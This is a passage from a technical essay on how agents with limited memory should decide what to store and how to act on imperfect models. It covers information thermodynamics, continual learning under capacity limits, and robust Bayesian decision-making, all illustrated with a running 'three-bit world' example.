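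If an agent could turn information about any part of the three-bit world's next step into work, the thresholds found earlier could also be expressed as temperatures. If the agent created its memory at 300 kelvin, recording the light would yield more work than it required only when the agent extracted work at temperatures above about 312 kelvin. For the season, the temperature would have to be above about 469 kelvin.

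*Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) studies engines in which a measurement doesn't always reveal where the particle is. It finds that the memories that waste the least energy often assign measurements to memory states at random, with calculated probabilities, instead of coarse-graining them. *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023) explains that when a measurement contains no usable information, choosing the memory state at random avoids using energy to record it.

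### When actions change what the agent sees next

These results all favor predictive memory, but they assume that the agent's outputs don't affect its later inputs. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. In each round, the agent receives an observation encoded in a physical carrier, such as a particle that can be in one of two positions. The agent changes the carrier's state to encode an action and updates its memory. The environment then produces the next observation based on the action.

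The agent can extract work by making the carrier and its memory, taken together, more random. Averaged over many rounds, the work per round is at most

H(A|M) − H(S|M),

in units of kT ln 2, where A is the action, S the observation that follows it and M the agent's memory just before that observation. The work capacity of an environment is the highest average that agents with finite memory can reach or approach.

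If actions don't affect observations, an agent can optimize the two terms separately. Fiderer and colleagues prove that, for every memory size, the most work-efficient agents choose completely random actions, don't remember them and predict observations as well as their memory allows. In the three-bit world, such an agent could extract 0.919 units of work per step by remembering the light, but only 0.531 by remembering the season.

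With feedback, predicting the next observation may require the agent to remember its last action. But remembering the action lowers H(A|M), the entropy of the action given the agent's memory. Fiderer and colleagues prove that this can make prediction and efficiency incompatible, using an environment where action 0 always leads to observation 0 and action 1 leads to either observation with equal probability. To predict as well as possible, the agent must know which action it took. H(A|M) is then zero, so the agent can't extract any net work. An agent with no memory that chooses action 0 about 71% of the time extracts 0.272 units per round, and no agent with memory does better.

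The main example varies r, the strength of the feedback from actions to observations. After observation 1, the next observation is always 0. After observation 0, the next observation matches the agent's action with probability (1 + r)/2. At r = 0, actions have no effect, and an agent that remembers the last observation can extract 0.333 units per round, compared with 0.082 for an agent without memory.

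The table compares the most efficient maximally predictive agent, calculated from the paper's formula, with an agent that remembers the last observation, chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, and forgets the result.

| Feedback, r | Maximally predictive agent | Coin-tossing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | −0.329 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | −0.035 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.340 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.694 | 0.333 |

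For any r above zero, a maximally predictive agent must know its action whenever the last observation was 0, which is when the action matters, so it loses the work it could have gained by randomizing that action. The coin-tossing agent isn't the best possible either. At r = 0.9, it could extract 0.403 units, more than the predictive agent, by choosing action 1 with probability 0.8 after observation 0. In numerical searches, Fiderer and colleagues found that the best agents between r = 0 and r = 1 remembered some of what would help them predict and forgot the rest. Agents with three or four memory states did no better than agents with two.

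The sudden drop near r = 0 occurs only if the agent is required to predict perfectly. At r = 0.01, the coin-tossing agent misses only about 0.00005 bits of predictive information per round, so an agent can predict almost perfectly and still be very efficient. The conflict between prediction and efficiency is larger at r = 0.5, where the same agent misses 0.126 bits.

Fiderer and colleagues conclude that predictive agents are generally inefficient when there is feedback. But they prove only that there are environments with feedback where this is true, and at r = 1 the predictive agent is again among the most efficient. The finding doesn't contradict Still and colleagues, whose proof excludes feedback. It also doesn't apply to the three-bit world, where the agent's actions never change the season, the light or the coin.

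### Molecular machines, brains and computers

The bounds are closest to practical relevance inside cells. Many molecular machines run on ATP, a fuel molecule that provides about 20 kT, enough to erase about 29 bits at Landauer's minimum or to maintain an exact copy of the season for about 60 steps. According to earlier work cited by Fiderer and colleagues, ribosomes, which build proteins by reading genetic instructions, use less than about ten times Landauer's minimum for this simple decoding and are far more efficient than the best supercomputers.

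Other molecular machines vary widely in efficiency. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (Brown and Sivak, 2019) reports that one motor in the enzyme that makes ATP can approach 100% efficiency in experiments, while kinesin, which carries cargo around the cell, dissipates most of its energy. Some dissipation is unavoidable, because a motor in equilibrium would step backwards as often as forwards. Still and colleagues cite nearly perfect motors as evidence that energy efficiency matters in evolution. That is plausible, but these experiments measure how efficiently motors convert chemical energy into motion, so they don't show that cells save energy by remembering only what is predictive.

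Brains and computers operate much further from the limit. If a human brain, which uses roughly 20 watts, erased ten bits per second at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, Landauer's minimum would be about 3 microwatts, less than a millionth of the brain's power. A computer that used one picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) to store a bit would use about 350 million times the minimum. Real devices have to work quickly and reliably, whereas reaching the minimum requires idealized, very slow operation.

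Energy limits how much brains and computers can remember, but these bounds currently have almost no influence on what they should remember. At one picojoule per bit, the difference of 0.637 kT between storing the coin and storing the light is less than a hundred-millionth of the total energy. An engineer would save far more energy by storing fewer bits or updating them less often, whether or not those bits predict anything.

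## Dividing limited capacity over time

An agent with little capacity can sometimes do better by continually replacing what it stores than by learning one model and never changing it, even in a world whose laws stay the same. Replacing what it stores does take more energy, because every memory update uses some.

### Tracking and convergence

A learner converges if its model settles as data accumulate, and tracks if it keeps adjusting its model to recent experience. Tracking is an obvious choice when the laws of the world change, but Sutton, Koop and Silver argued in 2007 that it can also help when they don't. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues explain in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the argument requires a world much more complex than the agent, in which events close together in time are related. The agent then does best to store what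 it will need soon and drop what it won't need until much later.

Their example is a program that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network eventually learns both patterns and has nothing left to learn. A network with room for only one does better by relearning each pattern when its season arrives, much as a person may relearn how to fill out a tax form every year.

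Whether relearning is worthwhile depends on how long each situation lasts. Suppose one variable in the three-bit world determines which of two complicated rules gives the right action. The rules are unrelated, so following the wrong one still gives the right action half the time. The agent can store only one rule at a time. It notices each change in the variable at once, but needs ten steps without another change to relearn the rule that now applies, and guesses until then.

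| Variable that determines the rule | Chance of ten steps without a change | Correct with one fixed rule | Correct with relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 75% | 95% |
| Season | 35% | 75% | 67% |
| Coin | 0.1% | 75% | 50% |

Relearning is better for the light but worse for the season, which usually changes before the agent has relearned it. For relearning to do equally well, a situation would have to last about 15 steps on average.

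Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that the world is bigger than any agent in it. Lewandowski and colleagues take this to mean that an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed solution and should instead keep updating an approximate one. The counting argument supports the claim about size, but continual updating helps only if situations also last long enough to be worth learning.

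### Long-run reward under a capacity limit

Kumar and colleagues turn this idea into an optimization problem. The designer looks for the policy with the highest average reward per step over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation per step. They measure the information in the agent's memory by its entropy and call the limit on this entropy the agent's information capacity.

Kumar and colleagues argue that, in practice, limited computation usually limits how much information an agent can store. A larger network takes more work to run and update, and a larger external record takes more work to search. In principle, an agent could avoid this limit by keeping a huge record and consulting only a few entries at a time.

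Under this objective, forgetting information does no harm if the agent will never need it again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. Many tests of continual learning instead measure accuracy on old tasks, whether or not those tasks will return. A weakness of the objective is that an average over an unlimited future ignores any finite period. For example, an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps scores the same as an otherwise identical agent that doesn't.

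For prediction, Kumar and colleagues divide the agent's excess log loss into the useful information in the history that the memory lacks and the loss from using the memory badly. If an agent in the three-bit world stores only the season and then forecasts even odds for everything, it loses 0.919 bits because it doesn't know the light and another 0.531 bits because it ignores the season it stored.

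The missing information can come from forgetting, when an update removes something useful from memory, or from what they call implasticity, when the agent fails to store something useful that it has just observed. Suppose a sensor reports the season and the light on alternate steps, and the agent has one bit of memory. When the light arrives, the agent can overwrite the season, which loses 0.32 bits about future readings, or ignore the light, which loses 0.86 bits. It can't avoid both losses, and which is worse depends on whether its goal is to predict or to earn reward.

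Many working systems use a cruder method, such as training a new model from scratch every month on the previous twelve months of data. This keeps the model current, but it wastes the computation that went into earlier models and prevents the system from learning anything that takes more than a year of data.

### Tracking a drifting average

The simplest tracking example in Kumar and colleagues is an agent that predicts a sequence of numbers, Y. Each number is a hidden mean θ plus noise, and θ drifts over time. The agent stores one number, U, and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

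U(t + 1) = U(t) + α[Y(t + 1) − U(t)].

The step size α determines how quickly the agent replaces old information. With α = 1, it remembers only the latest observation. If α shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, U converges to the average of everything the agent has seen.

For example, suppose each value of θ is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, θ has a long-run mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the observation noise also has variance 1. The best fixed estimate of θ is 0, and its mean squared error is 1 however precisely the agent stores it.

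Now limit the agent to C bits of mutual information between its memory and its history, by adding Gaussian noise to U at each update. If the agent multiplies U by the best constant before using it as an estimate, the mean squared error is

1 − G(α)(1 − 2^(−2C)),

where G(α) is the share of the variance of θ that a noiseless memory with step size α would explain.

| Step size α | Error with no capacity limit | Error with 2 bits | Error with 1 bit |
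|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

With the right step size, one bit about the recent past is more useful than a perfectly precise long-run average. Although the laws governing θ never change in this example, an agent that stops updating loses everything it had gained. Capacity affects the error but not the best step size, because C and α appear in separate factors. Kumar and colleagues also find that the best step size does not depend on capacity.

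### Agents inside an unbounded computation

In this formulation, the designer imposes the capacity limit. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive a limit from the agent's place in its environment. Conway's Game of Life is one environment that fits their definition. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. It can run any computer program, so a finite region of the grid can run an agent. Some cells hold the agent's internal state, and others serve as its inputs and outputs.

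If the input cells include everything outside the agent that can affect its next internal state, the rest of the grid acts as an environment that the agent only partly observes. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity is at most the size of its internal state space. That space is finite, so the agent can't produce some patterns of behavior. For example, an agent with 1,024 internal states and an unchanging input must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. A designer can always build a larger agent, but the grid will still be infinitely larger.

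They propose that such an agent should maximize its interactivity,

K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior),

where behavior includes both inputs and outputs, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behavior is simple. An agent that tosses coins also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behavior that is complex but becomes predictable once the past is known. The highest possible score increases with capacity.

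A high score doesn't require learning in the usual sense. A machine that replays a stored random string of 1,000 bits in a loop would score about 1,000 after its first pass, although only its position in the string changes. Lewandowski and colleagues treat any update of these automata's internal state as learning. To stop learning, the machine would have to stop updating its state entirely, which is much more drastic than fixing the weights of a trained network.

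No program can compute interactivity in general, so the agent's objective uses prediction error in place of complexity. The agent has a predictor of its own future behavior. The agent's score over the next few steps is the total squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the total squared error of a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's error is 10 and the learning copy's is 4, the score is 6. The agent therefore seeks behavior that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict.

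Their theorem states that an agent maximizing this score is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning. For the predictor, this follows from the definition, because the two copies are identical once it stops learning, which makes the score zero. For the policy, they argue that fixed behavior would eventually become fully predictable, leaving nothing more to learn.

### Linear and ReLU networks

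Lewandowski and colleagues tested how well networks can continue doing this. The agent had no external environment and observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step, the policy network planned ten actions ahead and adjusted its weights to increase the difference between the two prediction errors. The predictor was linear throughout.

One experiment compared policy networks with ReLU activations to deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function between them. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a changing wave that a linear predictor could follow only by continually updating. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and deepening it helped a lot.

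This is limited evidence about ReLU networks in general. The policy networks had at most four layers, so planning ten steps ahead meant calculating gradients through as many as 40 layers. This can make training unstable, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly explain the difference. The linear predictor may also have favored policies whose behavior a linear formula can follow.

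The larger objection is that the theorem concerns interactivity, not reward in general. In the three-bit world, an agent with a fixed rule can store the last season, take the matching action, and do as well as any agent that must act before seeing the next season. Further learning would not increase its reward, even though a frozen predictor would give it an interactivity of zero.

Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can also learn any behavior with the same level or less, including behavior that maximizes reward. Their experiment had no external reward, so it didn't test this. The argument that tracking helps an agent earn reward therefore depends on examples such as the electricity prices and the drifting average.

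### A general model and stored particulars

An agent that needs to recall particular events also has to divide its storage between records of those events and a general model. It stores the model only once, but each new record takes up additional space. A better model can make the records shorter, since the agent doesn't need to store what it can predict.

In the three-bit world, knowing how often the season repeats shortens a record of the season from 1 bit per step to 0.469. If storing the probability of a repeat takes 10 bits, the model saves more bits than it uses after 19 steps. A similar model of the light does so after 11 steps, and a model of the coin never does.

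*MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in the memory of agents that use websites. The system converts each observation into 1,024 codes with 64 possible values each, or 6,144 bits. A world model predicts each code from earlier observations and actions, so predictable codes take fewer bits to store. The system omits a code if the expected harm to later answers is small enough relative to the storage saved, then fills in the model's best guess when it recalls the observation.

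The table shows the effect of each stage on AMA-Bench, a test of memory for long web tasks.

| Version | Thousands of bits per observation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before conversion into codes | 263.0 | 43.75% |
| Codes alone | 7.1 | 43.27% |
| Codes compressed with the world model | 3.5 | 43.27% |
| Some codes also omitted | 2.3 | 43.58% |

Most of the saving came from the conversion into codes, which doesn't use the world model. The world model then reduced the remaining storage by about two-thirds.

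Deciding what to omit requires knowing what matters as well as what is predictable, because a web page may contain many unpredictable details that nobody will ask about. At equal harm to the answers, a rule based only on the model's uncertainty needed 42% more storage than the full rule, while omitting codes at random needed only 33% more.

To find the best model size, Zeng and colleagues trained world models of different sizes. With all codes kept and the full training data, the storage for each transition (one step from one observation to the next) fell from about 4,510 bits to 4,070 as the models grew. But each parameter takes 16 bits, so the total storage per transition is

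16P/N + R(P),

where P is the number of parameters, N is the number of transitions kept and R(P) is the storage for each one. In their main comparison, which allowed the system to omit codes, the total was lowest at around 5 to 7 million parameters.

The best model size increases with N because the model's storage is divided among more transitions. Zeng and colleagues calculate that it rises from about 0.54 million parameters for 10,000 transitions towards 29 million for very long histories. With only 10,000 transitions, a 29-million-parameter model would add about 46,000 bits per transition, far more than the 6,144 bits that each transition's uncompressed codes take up. If 28 million extra parameters saved 440 bits per transition, the total saving would match the storage they need after about a million transitions.

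These sizes come from a calculation that holds the measured R(P) fixed as the history grows, so they don't describe agents that ran for that long. The total also excludes the 9-billion-parameter language model whose features the system uses to encode observations. This omission doesn't change the best size for the world model, but the agent needs far more storage than the formula includes.

An agent can also vary how much of its model it uses in different situations. In *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) train a model to put the most useful information first in its internal description of a scene. The model then selects how much of that description to use for each task, based on the starting and goal images. On simulated control tasks, they report success rates up to about 7 percentage points higher than with models that use a fixed-size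 description, while using 56% less of the description on average. The agent plans with less information but still has to store the full model.

MemoWM's world model stays fixed after training. If the websites changed their layouts, its predictions would probably get worse and each record would take more bits. A long-lived agent would then have to weigh the extra storage against the computation needed to retrain the model. After retraining, it would still need the old model to reconstruct its old records, so it would have to keep both models or convert the records.

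## Deciding well with a model known to be wrong

An agent that knows its model leaves things out still has to act on it. Suppose an agent in the three-bit world can hold only two hypotheses about the season, that it repeats with probability 0.99 or with probability 0.6. The true probability is 0.9. The agent is offered a bet that pays 1 if the next season repeats and costs 20 if it doesn't, which at the true probability loses 1.1 on average.

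### Where belief settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian learning when no hypothesis is true. Under certain conditions, belief ends up within a limited set of hypotheses, which for independent observations are those with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to very large families of hypotheses, where the speed of learning depends on the size of the family and how much initial weight lies near the best hypotheses. If several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, belief need not converge, as when a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4.

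The season hypothesis of 0.99 is 0.21 bits from the truth and the hypothesis of 0.6 is 0.33 bits from it, so each transition shifts the odds towards 0.99 by 0.118 bits on average. After 100 transitions with 10 changes, the odds are about 3,600 to 1 in favor of 0.99. But the evidence varies widely between records, because a single change counts against 0.99 as much as seven repeats count for it. A record of 100 transitions has a 30% chance of favoring 0.6. If 0.99 were true, that chance would be less than one in a billion.

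Even when an agent's estimate converges to the right value, the agent can be too confident in it. Suppose it estimates an average from measurements whose variance is 4, but its model fixes the variance at 1. Its 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true average only 67% of the time. More data shrinks the intervals and the typical error at the same rate, so the coverage stays at 67%. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews ways to correct this. The simplest is to raise the likelihood (the probability of the data under a hypothesis) to a power below 1. A power of 1/4 corrects the intervals in this example, but when a model has several parameters, no single power generally corrects the intervals for all of them.

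### The nearest model can be the wrong one to act on

An agent that has settled on 0.99 expects to gain 0.79 from the bet and accepts it, while an agent that believed the worse-fitting 0.6 would expect to lose 7.4 and would refuse. The divergence measures how well a model forecasts under log loss, which does not depend on the stakes. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of a repeat is above 20/21, or about 0.952. The nearest hypothesis is above that threshold, but the true probability is below it.

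One remedy is to judge hypotheses by the decisions they lead to. Jewson describes generalized Bayesian methods that make each hypothesis's weight proportional to its initial weight times e^(−w × loss), where w scales a loss that the designer chooses. The loss could be what the agent would have lost on past bets by trusting the hypothesis. After 100 transitions with 10 changes, that loss is 110 for the hypothesis 0.99 and zero for 0.6. The odds in favor of 0.6 are then about 60,000 to 1 with w = 0.1, but only 3 to 1 with w = 0.01. The data and the loss don't determine w, so the designer has to calibrate it.

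The repair also works only for the bet it was learned on. If the agent instead wins 1 on a repeat and loses only 2 on a change, the bet gains 0.7 on average, but an agent that has learned to act as if the probability of a repeat were 0.6 refuses it.

### A failure in ordinary regression

Settling on the nearest hypothesis can also take far more data than expected. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated points by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew an input x between −1 and 1 and made the output y pure noise. On tails, they recorded the point (0, 0). A standard Bayesian learner averaged over polynomials of degree up to 50, all of which assumed the same amount of noise at every x. The nearest of these was a flat line, which started with substantial weight. Yet after 100 points, the learner fitted a curve that followed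 the noise.

In a related experiment, only four of 50 possible inputs affected the output. According to Grünwald and van Ommen's longer 2014 report of the same title, the squared error was about three times the optimum until there were 100 data points. The learner eventually recovered, but it took longer with 100 possible inputs. When the noise really was constant, standard learning worked very well. The experiments suggest that with infinitely many inputs the learner would never recover, though Grünwald and van Ommen stress that they haven't proved this. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

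The failure occurs because a mixture of bad models can forecast better than the best single one. In the season example, an agent with 77% of its belief on 0.99 and 23% on 0.6 forecasts a repeat with probability 0.9, the correct value. In the regression, a mixture of many wiggly curves gave forecasts that were narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere, which imitated the uneven noise in a way no single curve could. The mixture therefore had excellent log loss even though its curves were far from the truth.

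Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate. Their SafeBayes method chooses η in three steps:

1. For each candidate η, go through the data in order, updating belief with that η.
2. Before each update, calculate the log loss of every hypothesis on the new observation and average these losses according to current belief.
3. Choose the η with the smallest total.

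Averaging the hypotheses' losses, instead of taking the loss of their averaged forecast, avoids rewarding a good mixture of bad hypotheses. In the polynomial experiment, the method chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) proves, for a wider class of models, that a suitable η makes belief concentrate on the best approximation if extreme values are rare enough. It also reports gains on real data.

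Slower learning doesn't solve the problem with the bet, because the agent still converges on the nearest hypothesis. It needs about 27 typical transitions at the normal rate, or about 270 at a tenth of that rate, before it is confident enough in 0.99 to accept. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* that SafeBayes can't handle every problem of misspecification.

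### The penalized worst case

Instead of changing how the agent learns, a designer can change how it chooses. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, consider a decision maker who distrusts a model and wants a choice that also works reasonably well under similar ones. Let q be the model and u the payoff. The agent imagines an opponent who picks another distribution p to make the payoff low, but pays a penalty for moving away from q:

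minimize over p: E_p[u] + θ D(p‖q).

Here E_p is the average under p, and D is the divergence in natural-logarithm units. A large θ penalizes the opponent heavily for departing from the model, so it represents confidence in the model.

To solve this, let p* be proportional to q·e^(−u/θ), which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. The scaling constant is Z = E_q[e^(−u/θ)]. Taking logarithms gives u = θ(log q − log p* − log Z), and substituting this into the objective turns it into

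θ D(p‖p*) − θ log Z.

The first term is smallest, at zero, when p = p*, so the opponent chooses p* and the value of the choice is

−θ log E_q[e^(−u/θ)].

The agent never has to search through the alternatives, because the formula uses only its own model.

Suppose the agent can choose between a sure payment of 0.8 and a gamble that pays 1 if the season repeats and nothing otherwise. Its model gives the correct probability of a repeat, 0.9, but the agent doesn't know that this is correct. The sure payment is worth 0.8 at every θ.

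| θ | Chance of a repeat in the worst case | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt (infinite θ) | 90% | 0.90 | Gamble |
| 2 | 85% | 0.87 | Gamble |
| 1 | 77% | 0.84 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.75 | Sure 0.8 |

The criterion can also protect the agent that settled on 0.99. For any θ below about 7.8, that agent refuses the bet that costs 20. The threshold is much higher here because θ is in units of payoff, and this bet has much larger stakes.

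### Calibrating the penalty

Hansen and Sargent choose θ with detection error probabilities. The designer takes the worst-case distribution for a given θ and asks how often someone applying the best statistical test to the available data would confuse it with the agent's model. If confusion is rare, the data would probably have exposed the alternative already, so the agent has little reason to fear it. The designer raises θ until the error probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10%.

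For the gamble, the test counts how often the season has changed. The average of the two possible error rates is:

| θ | Error after 20 transitions | Error after 100 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3% | Below 0.01% |

More data therefore justifies a higher θ and bolder choices. The gamble becomes worse than the sure payment when θ falls below about 0.66, where the worst-case chance of a repeat is also about 66%. After 10 transitions, the error probability for the alternative with that chance of a repeat is 18%, so an agent that tolerates at most 10% refuses the gamble. After 20 transitions, the error probability is just under 10%, so the agent accepts.

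This calibration assumes that the agent's own model fits the same data. To make the agent with 0.99 refuse the costly bet, the worst case must include about a 13% chance of change. A test on 100 transitions would confuse 13% with 1% only about 0.3% of the time, so calibration would exclude that alternative and the agent would accept the bet. But 10 changes in 100 transitions are strong evidence against 0.99 itself, so the agent has to check whether its model fits before asking which small errors it might have missed.

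### Doubt and the price of risk

Economists have used this calibration to explain why investors demand such high average returns from shares. Over a long postwar period, quarterly consumption growth in the United States had a standard deviation of about 0.5%, and share returns implied a price of risk of around 0.25 per quarter. In a standard model, the price of risk is roughly the investor's risk aversion multiplied by that standard deviation, so risk aversion has to be about 50. An investor with that level of risk aversion would give up almost 9% of their wealth to avoid a bet with equal chances of winning or losing 10% of it.

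According to QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas and colleagues showed in 2009 that modest doubts about the model can replace most of this risk aversion. By a rough calculation, an investor with a risk aversion of 1 who uses the robust criterion demands the same price of risk if the worst case lowers average growth from about 2% a year to 1.5%. With 235 quarters of data, the best test would mistake one growth rate for the other about 3% of the time. If the worst case is instead chosen so that the test errs 10% of the time, its growth rate is about 1.65%, and it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the price of risk.

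Doubt is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the premium. The calculation doesn't show that investors reason this way, because we can't distinguish fear of slow growth from dislike of risk using prices alone.

### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

An agent may be unsure which of its models is right and also suspect that none is. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate the two. The agent has a set Q of structured models, which it takes seriously because it has scientific or other reasons for them. All other distributions are unstructured. The agent doesn't believe in them but uses them to guard against errors in the structured ones. With the divergence penalty, the value of a choice is

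min over q in Q: −θ log E_q[e^(−u/θ)].

The agent takes the minimum over Q because it doesn't know which of its models is right, and uses a finite θ because all of them may be wrong. Suppose its models put the chance of the season repeating at either 0.85 or 0.95, and the agent again chooses between the gamble and a certain payoff of 0.8.

| Doubt included | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| None (a single model, 0.9) | 0.90 |
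| Which model is right | 0.85 |
| Whether any is right (a single model, 0.9, with θ = 1) | 0.84 |
| Both, with θ = 1 | 0.77 |

The agent refuses the gamble only when it has both doubts.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive this kind of criterion from assumptions about two rankings. The first ranks one option above another only if it has the higher penalized value under every structured model, so it leaves some pairs unranked. The second determines what the agent chooses, so it must rank every pair. Two assumptions, consistency and caution, connect the rankings. Consistency requires the agent's choices to follow the first ranking whenever it ranks a pair. Caution requires the agent to take a sure payment over an uncertain option unless the first ranking places the uncertain option at least as high.

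In the example, the penalized value of the gamble is 0.77 under one model and 0.92 under the other. A sure 0.8 lies between these values, so the first ranking doesn't rank it against the gamble, and a cautious agent takes the sure payment. The criterion takes a minimum because the gamble is worth only as much as the largest sure payment it at least matches under every model.

This agent turns down the gamble even though both models give it an average payoff above 0.8. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent within their framework always follows such unanimous rankings only if it has no fear of misspecification. When two bets offer the same two prizes, however, an agent using the divergence penalty never prefers the bet that all its models give a lower chance of winning the better prize.

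The 2025 version also allows criteria that weight the models by probability instead of using the lowest value. With equal weights on the two penalized values, the gamble would be worth 0.84 and the agent would take it.

### Learning when actions affect the evidence

When an agent's choices affect what it observes, which model fits best depends on how the agent behaves. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable outcome for such cases. Each agent plays the best strategy given its beliefs, and those beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses that diverge least from the data the agents' strategies generate. The definition includes Nash equilibrium as a special case when the agents' models are correct.

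For example, a commuter can take road A or road B, and each is clear half the time. The commuter considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, A is clear half the time and B 90% of the time, and under the second the figures are reversed. A commuter who believes the first takes B, finds it clear only half the time, and shifts towards the second. The commuter then switches to A, finds it clear only half the time, and shifts back towards the first.

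Neither road is a stable choice on its own. In equilibrium, the commuter uses each road half the time and considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The commuter then expects either road to be clear 70% of the time, but keeps finding them clear less often than that. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learning without assuming that the agent settles on one action, because sometimes the agent never does.

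These learners choose as if one of their hypotheses were true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that this leaves out concern about misspecification, and cite later work by Giacomo Lanzani that includes that concern.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, introduced in 2020, makes each hypothesis a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "the season repeats with probability between 0.6 and 0.99" contains the truth although neither endpoint is true. The agent's hypotheses only need to include a set that contains the true process, which is much easier to provide than the process itself.

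*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops the learning theory. Some of its hypotheses cover only one recommended action in each situation. Under such a hypothesis, the immediate reward plus a number representing the value of the next state will average at least c. In the three-bit world, a simple example is that matching the last season earns at least 0.85 per step. An agent can test this by following the recommendation. If the lower bound were 0.95 instead, the agent would be about 50 rewards short after 1,000 steps, far more than chance would explain, and could discard the hypothesis. If rewards stay at or above the bound, the agent does at least as well as the hypothesis predicts, even if the omitted details are complicated.

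Regret here is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the best policy could guarantee if the agent knew which set contained the truth. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine when total regret grows at most as fast as some fixed power, less than one, of the number of steps. These results don't ensure that an agent with limited computation can run the algorithm.

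The value of the guarantee also depends on the set. If the agent knows only that the season repeats with probability between 0.6 and 0.99, it rightly refuses the bet that costs 20. It also refuses the one that costs 2, because that bet loses 0.2 on average if the probability is 0.6. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that such agents do better in the worst case, which is the measure they are designed to optimize. This doesn't imply that they earn more reward on average.

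### Excessive caution and the choice of alternatives

The most common objection to robust choice is that it is too cautious. As θ approaches zero, a gamble's value approaches its worst payoff, so the agent would take a sure 0.01 over a 90% chance of 1. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, concede that an agent that allows for too many ways a model could be wrong may be left with little useful guidance for its decision.

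Calibration is the main reply to the concern about excessive caution, since it excludes alternative models that, if true, would have shown up in the data. It limits caution but doesn't show that the remaining caution is worthwhile. An agent that refuses the gamble gives up 0.1 per step if its model is right and gains 0.25 if the true chance of a repeat is 55%. Whether refusing is better on average depends on how often the agent's models are that badly wrong, which it can learn only from its record with similar models.

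A deeper objection is that the set of alternatives is itself a model and can be wrong too. Even the choice of penalty affects decisions. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also consider a penalty based on squared differences in probability, under which the gamble is worth its mean minus its variance divided by 2θ. At θ = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.81 under this penalty and the agent accepts it, but it is worth 0.75 under the divergence penalty and the agent refuses. The same θ doesn't represent the same doubt under both penalties, so a designer should calibrate θ separately for each. This makes the result less arbitrary, but the agent still guards against different errors under each penalty.

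Proponents can reply that the alternatives don't have to identify causes. If something unknown makes the season change more often, the worst case covers that effect. But this works only for outcomes with positive probability under the model. Any alternative that gives a positive probability to an outcome with zero probability has infinite divergence from the model, so an agent that has never conceived of a third season gets no protection against one.

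The agent could add a vague "something else" to its list of outcomes, but its choices may then depend heavily on a guess. Suppose it moves a probability of 0.001 from the zero payoff to an unspecified disaster with a payoff of −10. The gamble's average payoff falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. At θ = 1, however, its robust value falls from 0.84 to −3.11, because the worst case makes the disaster 98% likely. At θ = 4, the worst case makes it only 1.5% likely, and the gamble is worth 0.83, so the agent takes it. A history of 100 steps without a disaster rules out the 98% figure but is weak evidence against 1.5%.

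## When a false model is good science

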